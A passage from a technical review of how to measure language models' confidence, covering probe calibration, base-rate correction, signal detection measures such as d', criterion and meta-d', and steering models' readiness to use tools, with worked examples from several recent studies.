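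The penalty's effect also depends on the number of labels. Scikit-learn, which Koyun used, sums the loss over examples, so each extra example weakens the penalty relative to the data. Koyun kept the same penalty setting for training sets of 7 to 262,144 images. The probes were underconfident in 252 of 288 combinations of model, dataset and amount of training data.

A probe that judges a whole answer must also pool its tokens' activations. For a linear probe, averaging the activations is the same as averaging the tokens' scores. If one token in ten scores 8 and the others 0, the average is 0.8 and the probability 0.69. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. With all the weight on the high-scoring token, the probability would be 0.9997. Covariance pooling averages products of learned projections, which captures how coordinates vary together. Because it multiplies activations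 by each other, making them 10% longer raises its features by 21%, compared with 10% for plain averaging. Training can offset such differences in scale if they are constant, but not if they vary from text to text.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of pooling on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to predict news events. Their probes predicted whether each forecast would prove correct, using all 36 of the model's layers and seven points in its written reasoning. Attention and covariance probes separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident, while the covariance probes were much better calibrated. They went on to use an attention probe at layer 20 (AUROC 0.747) and a covariance probe at layer 21 (AUROC 0.756).

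Sarfati and colleagues used the raw probabilities throughout, arguing that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss already calibrates a probe. This evidently did not calibrate the attention probes. Fitting one temperature to each probe would show whether the two kinds of probe differ only in scale.

A more flexible probe can be better or worse calibrated than a linear one. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the average calibration error in Koyun's experiments by 0.128 when only 1% of the labels were available, while the AUROC rose by 0.015 at most. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for language models, with neural-network probes much worse calibrated than linear ones when trained on 600 examples per domain. The results may differ because Koyun's linear probes were underconfident, so a probe that could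 fit the labels more closely moved the scores in the right direction.

### When the base rate changes

Probabilities can also go wrong because positive cases are rarer in use than they were in training. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases returns 0.90. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 2.20. If only 5% of cases are positive where the probe is used, the starting log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 instead of 0, so

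corrected log-odds = 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 (after rounding), which is a probability of 0.32.

Counting cases gives the same answer. If 9% of positive cases and 1% of negative cases produce this evidence, then 1,000 of each will include 90 positives and 10 negatives with the evidence, so 90% of the cases with it are positive. With 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, the counts are 45 and 95, so only 32% are positive.

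The correction subtracts 2.94 from b and leaves w unchanged. The example below shows its effect on 10,000 cases, 500 of them positive, for two bell curves with d' = 2. The probe flags every case with a probability above 0.5.

| Probabilities | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Share of flags that are right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 421 | 1,507 | 22% | 2 | 0 |
| Corrected for the base rate | 159 | 64 | 71% | 2 | 1.47 |

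The criterion moves by 1.47 standard deviations and sensitivity stays the same. A hospital that cared much more about missed cases than false alarms might still prefer the results in the first row, but it should get them by lowering its cutoff rather than by trusting probabilities that are too high.

Calibration error also depends on the base rate. Koyun found that keeping each hospital's slides in separate training and test sets produced sets that ranged from 0.1% to 83% tumour images. Comparing calibration across them would mostly have measured differences in tumour prevalence, so Koyun balanced every set.

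The correction assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same as before. If the wording changes too, both the scale and the threshold may need refitting. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 on medical questions in different registers, or styles of language. The probes' average calibration error was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits one multiplier and one constant to the scores, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration sample.

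### Probes and direct questions since 2023

Early studies found that probes were somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers inferred that models "know" the truth but state something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this claim using three sets of questions and two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities each model gave to candidate answers with those from a linear probe on its last layer.

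| GPT-J accuracy | Direct question | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true or false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In most cases where the probe and the model disagreed, at least one of them had low confidence. Only on CREAK was the probe often right with high confidence while the model was wrong with high confidence, and the probe also made many errors there. Liu, Casper and colleagues concluded that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. This must involve more than a change of scale, because rescaling doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. A misplaced threshold could explain part of the 50.4% on CREAK, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

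The comparison was also uneven, because the probe learned from many labelled examples and the model answered without any. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, GPT2-XL beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but scored 1.7 points lower on BoolQ.

Later studies report both AUROC and calibration error, which helps to separate the two kinds of advantage. The first row below comes from *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) and the rest from Sarfati and colleagues. For mathematics, each "alternative" column shows the result of whichever alternative did best on that measure.

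| Model and task | Alternative to the probe | AUROC: probe | AUROC: alternative | ECE: probe | ECE: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Highest output probability | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news | Stated confidence | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news | Stated confidence | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, news | Stated confidence | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
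| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Token probabilities | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, mathematics | Token probabilities (AUROC), recalibrated stated confidence (ECE) | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

In the first two rows, the probe ranks answers no better than the alternative, and its only advantage is in calibration. For SmolLM3-3B, that advantage disappeared once both scores were recalibrated, leaving errors of 0.031 for the probe and 0.024 for the output probability. The Eternis comparison did not include recalibration. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and a simple correction fitted to past forecasts might have removed much of the gap.

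The other four rows do show better ranking, but the evidence for GLM-4.7-Flash is weaker because it often drafted its answer in the reasoning that the probe read. On the 423 forecasts without such a draft, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe still had a lead after a similar check. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also finds that probes on models that grade other models' answers have a higher AUROC than several measures based on output probabilities. So the 2023 explanation still fits some models, but probes can improve ranking as well as calibration.

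### What each control rules out

A probe can have a high AUROC for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Each of the following controls tests one of them.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A faulty evaluation, or leaks between training and test data | Real patterns in the text, such as topic |
| Control task with arbitrary but consistent labels | A probe flexible enough to memorise almost anything | Whether the real label reflects uncertainty |
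| Classifier on words, length and format | Surface features of the text | Difficulty that takes understanding to see |
| Same probe on a separate text encoder | Difficulty that any capable reader could infer | Signals also present in the model's output |
| Output entropy, fitted to the same labels | Uncertainty already visible in the output | Whether the model uses the probed direction |
| Activation norm alone | Overall length of the vector | Information in its direction |
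| Held-out topics | Patterns tied to particular subjects | Patterns shared by all the topics |

Shuffling the labels is the easiest test for a probe to pass. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes scored close to chance when they were trained on shuffled labels or given activations from the wrong examples. A probe that had only learned that chemistry questions are hard would pass both tests. A separate text encoder is a better check for this problem, because it can detect hard questions but has no access to the internals of the model under study. If it predicts the model's errors as well as the probe does, the probe may be reading question difficulty rather than anything specific to the model.

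A probe learns its scale and threshold from the labels, so a fair entropy baseline needs a small classifier, trained on the same labels, to convert entropy into a probability. Villuri and colleagues use the output margin in a similar role.

### A probe against fitted entropy

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) ran many of these controls on a single problem in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote families of four physics questions that differ only in one detail, and confirmed symbolically that this detail cannot affect the answer. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J each time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the first version and the last.

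They labelled a family "sensitive" if the log-probability of the right answer was at least 0.5 nats lower in any other version than in the first. A linear probe predicted this label from the activation at the end of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. The test covered 135 families, 70 of them sensitive, and each family was scored by a probe that had not been trained on it.

| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Sensitive families missed |
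|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18 | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Fitted output entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Nine measurements without activations | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| The same nine plus activations | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

The last column uses a threshold that flags 10% of the stable families. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Predicting the base rate for every family would give a score of 0.25.

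The probe would have appeared well ahead if the only baseline had been a classifier that used just the words of the prompt, which had an AUROC of 0.651. But the probe led entropy by only 0.033. Mishra and colleagues scored both predictors on the same 10,000 random resamples of the families, and 95% of the differences fell between −0.074 and 0.141. If the true difference is 0.033, a 95% interval would need roughly 1,400 families to exclude zero. The probe's AUROC is also slightly inflated because it comes from layer 18, the best of 28. A separately tuned probe that read only one version of each question reached 0.747.

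Whether the probe generalizes is even less certain. About 71% of the families shared a template cluster with families in the training data. With whole areas of physics held out, the AUROC was 0.750, but the runs with shuffled labels averaged 0.734. Properly shuffled labels should give about 0.5, so the control's high score needs to be explained before the 0.750 can count as evidence of transfer.

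On fifteen families written after training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.820, but much of that came from telling two types of family apart. The probe tended to score one type higher, and eight of the ten families of that type were sensitive, compared with two of the five families of the other type. Within each type, the AUROC was below 0.69.

### Which score to report

If the scores are used only to decide which answers to check first, AUROC is the main figure. Reports should also give the error rates at the threshold people will use, since the two measures can rank methods differently. In the physics study, the probe had the higher AUROC, but entropy missed fewer sensitive families at the chosen threshold.

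Calibration matters once someone treats the score as a probability. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must decide whether to call an external tool. If a correct call gains one point, a wrong call loses k points and doing nothing scores zero, the model should act when its probability of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With a penalty of nine points, the cutoff is 0.9. If calls that the probe scores just above 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, the model will lose points on average by making them.

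However, calibration error should not be reported alone. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, Subramani and colleagues compared a kernel-regression baseline with a random forest that used the output probability and the logit-lens readings of every layer. The calibration error was 0.039 for the baseline and 0.040 for the forest, but when each wrong call lost one point, the baseline scored 0.027 points per question and the forest scored 0.100. In an extreme case from Koyun's study, the general-purpose image model CLIP ranked first of eight on calibration after temperature scaling but last on AUROC for one set of breast-tissue images. Its probe, trained on only 33 images, had put 92% of the test images in a single class.

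Small samples also inflate calibration error. If 135 perfectly calibrated predictions were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.1. The physics study reported errors of 0.104 for the probe and 0.091 for entropy, which are therefore no evidence that either was miscalibrated or that entropy was better calibrated than the probe.

To compare two readouts, researchers need to measure each one's AUROC and its calibration error before and after the same recalibration. If the AUROCs match and recalibration removes the difference in calibration error, as it did for SmolLM3-3B, the probe improves the scale or threshold of the scores but not their ranking.

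Both measures also need checking wherever the probe will be used. Koyun trained probes on one set of pathology images and tested them on another. Adding training labels made calibration on the new set worse in 35 of the 40 cases where the AUROC there was below 0.85, but in only 3 of the 152 where it was above 0.85.

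## Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately

An AUROC cannot show where a model's threshold between two answers lies. A full signal detection analysis estimates both sensitivity and criterion from the same labelled trials:

1. Define the signal and noise trials. For the logic questions, valid conclusions are signal and invalid ones are noise, whatever the model answers.
2. Choose a score, such as the margin between YES and NO.
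3. Slide a threshold across the scores to trace the ROC curve.
4. Fit the curve twice, once with bell curves of equal width and once with the widths free to differ.
5. Correct any rate of exactly 0 or 1.
6. Resample the trials many times to get an interval for each estimate.

The model's actual answers supply one point on the curve, at a margin of zero, and c describes where that point lies.

The score can reflect more than the evidence. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the score. Correct answers from reference lists mostly had lower log-probabilities than the models' own wrong answers, so sensitivity came out near zero. When randomly chosen wrong answers replaced the models' own, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. The log-probability evidently depends on how natural a phrase is for the model as well as whether it is right.

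To correct extreme rates, Cacioli and Dong et al. both add half a hit to the hit count and one trial to the total. With 600 hits out of 600, the corrected rate is 600.5/601 and z is 3.14, compared with 2.14 for 30 hits out of 30. The same perfect hit rate therefore adds one unit more to d' in the larger test, so a d' computed from a corrected rate depends partly on the number of trials.

Resampling should keep related trials together. Each invalid logic question is an edited copy of a valid one, so the two should be drawn together. Dong and colleagues resample whole situations because many of their questions share the same text.

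### When one class varies more than the other

The usual formula for d' assumes bell curves of equal width. Suppose instead that the noise scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the signal scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. At a threshold t, z(FA) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Eliminating t gives a straight line:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA).

This line is the z-ROC. Its slope, s = 1/σ, is the standard deviation of the noise scores divided by that of the signal scores, so a slope below 1 means the signal scores vary more. With μ = 2 and σ = 1.5, the slope is 0.67, and d' depends on the threshold.

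| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' from this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 75% | 16% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.00 |

Anyone who computed d' from the answers alone would conclude that the stricter observer knows more, although all three rows come from the same two curves. The unequal-variance index avoids this:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)].

It equals 1.57 in every row, which for bell curves means an AUROC of 0.87. (*LLMs as Signal Detectors* prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead, which would make d_a change with the threshold.)

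Dong and colleagues encountered this problem after retraining Qwen3-8B to answer Yes more readily. One of their tests was QuestBench, in which the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to solve. The criterion moved by 1.99 towards Yes. The AUROC of the model's log-probability margins fell slightly, by 0.012, yet d' rose by 0.72, which on its own would suggest that the model had become much better at spotting incomplete problems.

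The original model's ROC slope, 1.42, explains nearly all of the rise. If moving the threshold raises z(FA) by x, it raises z(H) by s × x. Then d' rises by (s − 1)x, while c falls by ½(s + 1)x. Dividing one by the other gives

change in d' = 2(s − 1)/(s + 1) × shift towards Yes,

which comes to 0.69. On CaT-Bench, a test about the order of steps in recipes, the slope was 0.80, and the formula predicts a fall of 0.13 where the actual fall was 0.14. The predicted changes on the other three benchmarks are all below 0.1, too small for a real test.

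### A hit rate near 100%

Unequal variances distort d', but a hit rate at its ceiling makes d' and c impossible to tell apart. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models can distinguish words they produced from words a user gave them. In the first experiment, the model either copied a complete word pair or supplied the second word itself, then judged where that word had come from. The signal trials were those in which the model had supplied the word.

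Every model recognised all of its own words. After correction the hit rate was about 0.997 for each of them, so z(H) was always about 2.75. Putting this into the two formulas gives

d' = 2.75 − z(FA) and c = −½[2.75 + z(FA)], so c = d'/2 − 2.75.

Both d' and c now depend on a single measurement, the rate at which a model wrongly claims the user's words as its own. Gemma 3 12B did this for 52% of the user's words in one version of the task, giving a d' of 2.70 and a c of −1.40. Llama 3.3 70B did it for 5.6% in another version, giving a d' of 4.34 and a c of −0.58. A d' of 2.70 would normally count as excellent, yet Gemma did no better than chance on the user's words. It may have had good evidence and a strong bias towards answering "mine", or weaker evidence and a different bias. Ranjan and colleagues note in their supplement that neither number can separate sensitivity from bias here.

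A harder task would lower the hit rate, and a graded score might still separate the classes where the answers cannot. The second experiment made the task harder by delaying the source question until after a whole list of words. But in its shorter version, each conversation tested only five words of each kind, so the correction limits a rate to 5.5/6, and d' cannot exceed 2.77 however well a model does.

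### Confidence in right and wrong answers

All of this concerns type-1 sensitivity, where the task defines the two classes. In type-2 sensitivity, the classes are the model's right and wrong answers. For example, suppose a model answers 400 valid and 400 invalid logic questions and gets 300 of each right.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 268 | 332 | 600 |
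| Wrong | 43 | 157 | 200 |

The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, 268/600 or 0.447. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, 43/200 or 0.215. With a single cutoff between high and low confidence, the type-2 AUROC is (1 + 0.447 − 0.215)/2 = 0.62.

To judge whether 0.62 is good, we need to know how much evidence the model had. An ideal observer's type-2 AUROC is 0.66 when its d' is 1 and 0.80 when its d' is 2, assuming it favours neither answer and uses a fine-grained confidence scale. Both observers use all their evidence when they set their confidence, but the second has more of it, so type-2 AUROCs from tasks of different difficulty are not directly comparable.

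The measure called meta-d' tries to correct for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. The ideal observer answers according to which side of the threshold the evidence falls on, and its confidence is the distance from the threshold. With no lean, a d' of 2μ and a confidence cut at distance k, it gives high confidence to

- Φ(μ − k)/Φ(μ) of its right answers, and
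- Φ(−μ − k)/Φ(−μ) of its wrong ones,

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the reverse of z. Setting these equal to 0.447 and 0.215 gives μ ≈ 0.50 and k ≈ 1.00, so meta-d' is about 1.01. The answers themselves have a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, for a d' of 1.35. The ratio meta-d'/d' is therefore about 0.75. Put in counts, an ideal observer with a d' of 1.35 that was confident in 43 wrong answers would have been confident in 318 right ones, not 268.

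The ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, bell curves of equal width, and the same evidence behind both the answer and the confidence. It also needs a d' well above zero, because it divides by d'. The all-YES model from the logic experiment is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, and its confidence grows with the margin, so its type-2 AUROC is 0.89, the same as the AUROC of its margins. But the d' of its answers is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

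*metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) provides software for 17 such measures, all of which the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev compared in 2025. The measures differ in how much they depend on task performance, response bias and a general tendency to be confident, and none is best for every design. The package includes a simulated observer whose confidence uses all of its evidence, so its true ratio is 1, and the estimate from 800 trials is 0.955. Estimates from smaller samples can be much less stable, especially when some confidence categories have few trials.

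Pooling different kinds of trial can also distort a type-2 score. In the delayed version of the word task, telling Llama 3.3 70B whether each judgment was correct raised its average d' from 2.01 to 2.28, but its type-2 AUROC, pooled over both kinds of word, fell to 0.34, well below chance. But for the user's words alone, its confidence tracked correctness better than it had without feedback. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low pooled score to differences in confidence between the two kinds of word.

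### Temperature and the two large trial studies

In experiments with people, researchers can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity, for example by paying more for hits than they deduct for false alarms. Changing a language model's temperature does not shift the criterion for sampled answers when there are two options, because the probability of YES at a margin of zero is one half at any temperature. A higher temperature only makes the sampled answers track the evidence less closely.

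Cacioli tested the analogy on open-ended questions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials. Cacioli treated right answers as signal trials and wrong answers as noise trials, and used the average log-probability of the answer as the score.

Temperature changed both the AUROC and the criterion. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the AUROC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, far more than the 0.016 that the study treated as negligible. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857, the criterion moved from −2.51 to −1.43, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The model had not learned anything. At a high temperature it samples more unlikely answers, many of them wrong, and their low log-probabilities probably make them easy to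 tell from correct ones.

The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, which would mean that the log-probabilities of right answers vary more than those of wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) casts doubt on those values. It reanalysed the original three models and added Gemma-2-9B, for a total of 224,000 trials. The table compares the two analyses on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, both using the original labels for which answers were right.

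| Model | Slope, first analysis | Slope, later analysis | AUROC, first analysis | AUROC, later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.773 | 0.831 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.713 | 0.855 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.836 | 0.839 |

The likely reason is the binning. The first analysis divided the range of log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, so confident answers could crowd into the top few. The later one used eight bins with equal numbers of answers. The later analysis is also more consistent, with d_a and AUROC agreeing closely for every model. In the first analysis, Mistral's d_a was 1.97, which implies an AUROC of 0.92 if the distributions are normal, but the reported AUROC was 0.713.

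Crowding would be worst at low temperatures, where most answers have high probability, so it might also explain part of the rise in AUROC. The first study reports that its AUROCs held up when it used other bins, which is hard to reconcile with the table. In the later study, a related measure of how informative confidence is stayed nearly flat between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for the three instruction-tuned models. It changed substantially only for the base model, and the two analyses agree on that model's AUROC.

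The criterion values are even less reliable. These models always gave an answer and never decided whether to accept it, so c depends on where the log-probabilities fall among bins that stayed fixed as the temperature changed. Mistral's c at the lowest temperature was −2.88, with an interval of zero width. That value was also the lower end of two other intervals, so it looks like a lower limit set by the method.

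The absence of a two-way decision also rules out meta-d'. If a researcher computes d' from correctness and confidence because there is nothing else to compute it from, then d' and meta-d' come from the same table and their ratio stays near 1. Cacioli found that the remaining variation in the ratio followed the z-ROC slope almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. An earlier version of the paper had used this ratio, and the current version replaces it with

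information about correctness carried by confidence / entropy of correctness.

In the worked table, 75% of the answers are right, so the entropy of correctness is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether confidence was high or low reduces it to 0.779 bits on average, or by about 4%. This measure doesn't assume normal distributions or a two-way choice, but it depends on how finely one divides the confidence scores.

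On TriviaQA, the share was 0.300 for the base Llama, 0.263 for Llama-Instruct, 0.206 for Mistral and 0.151 for Gemma. Type-2 AUROC ranked the models in the same order, so this simpler measure would have led to the same conclusions. The ranking also matched how much accuracy each model gained by answering only the half of the questions it was most confident about. The base Llama gained 26.3 points and Gemma gained 17.4. Every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology questions.

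The results depended on the labels as much as on the measure. The automatic scorer often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's. With those labels, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. After a correction that raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0%, the rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions, the other question set. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim. The corrected slopes run from 0.78 to 1.18, so confidence varies more for right answers than for wrong ones in some models and less in others.

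### The confidence scale offered to the model

The numerical confidence a model states also depends on the scale it is given. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models for their confidence on several scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used just three values for at least 78% of its answers, typically round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100.

| Model | meta-d'/d', 0–100 | 0–20 | 60–100 |
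|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Accuracy on the questions stayed about the same. The 0–20 scale did better than 0–100 for all seven models compared, and the advantage held in smaller checks with different temperatures and prompts. Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale as an alternative to the standard one.

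But they compute both d' and meta-d' from confidence and correctness, a construction that Cacioli rejects, so the ratio does not measure how much of the evidence behind an answer reaches the stated confidence. Their fixed cut-offs between high and low confidence cause another problem. They rescale every range to run from 0 to 1 and set one cut-off at 0.9. A stated 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale and counts as high, but on the 60–100 scale it becomes (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 and counts as low. A model that keeps saying 95 out of habit would therefore be reclassified from high to low confidence. The drop on the 60–100 scale may reflect a shifted criterion as well as less informative confidence, and comparing full type-2 ROC curves would help separate the two.

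### A zero that models can share

Criteria measured on different models' log-probabilities have no common zero. Even on a benchmark with right answers, c is measured from the midpoint between the means of the benchmark's two classes. Suppose a model's threshold is at a margin of 1, and the invalid and valid conclusions have mean margins of −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The midpoint is 0, so c is 1. If the benchmark's errors are made subtler and the invalid conclusions' mean rises to 0, the midpoint moves to 1 and c becomes 0, although the model's threshold hasn't changed.

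FlipAct, which Dong and colleagues released in October 2026, calculates the evidence for each question by rule instead. A question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The situation has a state v, a whole number with the goal at zero, and the tool moves the state by a fixed amount m. The evidence score is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

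ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

The right answer is Yes only if ΔU is above zero. A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to zero, so ΔU is +2, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes it to −5, so ΔU is −3. In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the values of ΔU are −2 for the humidifier and +3 for the dehumidifier. A model needs the same knowledge of the tools in both rooms, but the right answers are reversed. Language models estimated what each tool does, and the rule determined the right answers from those estimates. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions performed at chance.

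For each model, Dong and colleagues fit the curve

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ))).

The slope a is the sensitivity, and the criterion τ is the score at which the curve crosses one half. Qwen3-8B has a slope of 0.44 and a τ of +2.78. Its fitted probability of a Yes answer is about 42% for a helpful tool with a score of +2 and 11% for a harmful one at −2. Qwen3-32B has a slope of 0.58 and a τ of +0.14, so its probabilities at the same two scores are 75% and 22%.

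The study covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-0.6B answered Yes to every question, as it had on the logic questions, so its curve could not be fitted. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. Among 18 models with reliable estimates, sensitivity correlated with d' on three of four other benchmarks, at 0.67 to 0.70, but not at all on the fourth. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion and reasoning switched off, 18 were biased against answering Yes. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

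The smooth curve is more a convenient summary than a description of the models' behavior. For those 21 models, the median share of Yes answers was as follows.

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Yes | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The models respond to whether the tool points in the right direction, but hardly at all to how much it helps. They accept tools with a score of zero about as often as helpful ones, and in this set the zero-score tools always overshoot slightly. The shared zero therefore depends partly on the convention for counting a small overshoot.

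In 9 of the 21 models, the share of Yes stays below one half at every score, so τ marks a crossing that appears only in the fitted curve. τ also depends on sensitivity, since it is very close to −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d'. With a c of 0.5, τ is about 1.5 for a model with a d' of 1 and about 3.1 for a model with a d' of 0.5. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank of τ. A common scale also does not make the criterion a fixed trait. Across the 18 models, τ was almost unrelated to c on two of the other benchmarks and weakly related to it on a third. The correlation on the fourth was 0.51, but it depended on three models.

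### Reluctance to act, or a preference for "No"

A model could have a high τ because it demands strong evidence or because it tends to answer No to anything. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where No means that the person should use it. They then recoded the answers so that every curve gives the chance of recommending the tool. A preference b for the word "No" raises τ under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one, while a true threshold τ_d stays put:

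τ(original) = τ_d + b and τ(reversed) = τ_d − b.

So τ_d is the average of the two and b is half their difference.

| Model | τ, original | τ, reversed | τ_d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.4 | −2.7 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.5 | +3.1 | +2.8 | −0.3 |

Gemma is very cautious. Qwen also looks very cautious under the original wording, but it answers No under both wordings, even when No amounts to recommending the tool. Four of the 16 models tested showed Qwen's pattern, with b between +3 and +4 and τ_d within one unit of zero. The other twelve stayed cautious after the correction, though several of the curves for the reversed wording fitted poorly.

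### Moving the criterion

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a model's own Yes and No answers on FlipAct from its residual stream. They then added the probe's direction to the model's activations while it answered questions from the tool-use benchmark When2Call. This raised the share of cases in which a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model called the tool from 37% to 55%. Its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by about three points.

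All five models in the main test shifted towards acting, by varying amounts. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 shifted significantly, but only four also passed controls with random directions and with directions linked to refusal and flattery. These results are weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the researchers chose the steering strength from settings that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

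A second experiment trained the shift into the models' weights. Each of four models learned to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy on half of the FlipAct questions and was tested on the other half.

| Model | a before | a after | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
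| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

None of the changes in sensitivity was significant, but some could still be large. An equivalence test bounded the change at 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma. The test was inconclusive for the other two models, and Mistral's estimated loss of 0.17 is more than a quarter of its starting value. Five other benchmarks give stronger evidence that sensitivity changed little, since the AUROC of the answer log-probabilities changed by at most 0.012 on them. Training on the right answers instead raised *a* by 0.5 to 1.2 and also brought τ close to zero.

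On FlipAct, most of the shift was a stronger preference for "Yes". Under the reversed wordings, where "Yes" means not using the tool, the retrained models recommended the tool less often than before. To find out whether anything else had changed, Dong and colleagues trained two further models to imitate a copy whose only change was a constant bonus for "Yes". On two benchmarks whose answers don't include that word, the models trained on steered copies moved further towards acting than these two did. The extra shift in c was only 0.03 to 0.07, which suggests a small increase in general readiness to act.

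Whether such a shift helps depends on how cautious the model already is. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points on benchmarks where a model had been too cautious, and fell by almost ten points in one case where it had already been too ready to act. Fifty labelled examples were usually enough to choose the direction and size of the correction. When the answer was a single token, adding a constant to that token's score worked at least as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases.

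## Locating where knowledge is lost between hidden state and answer

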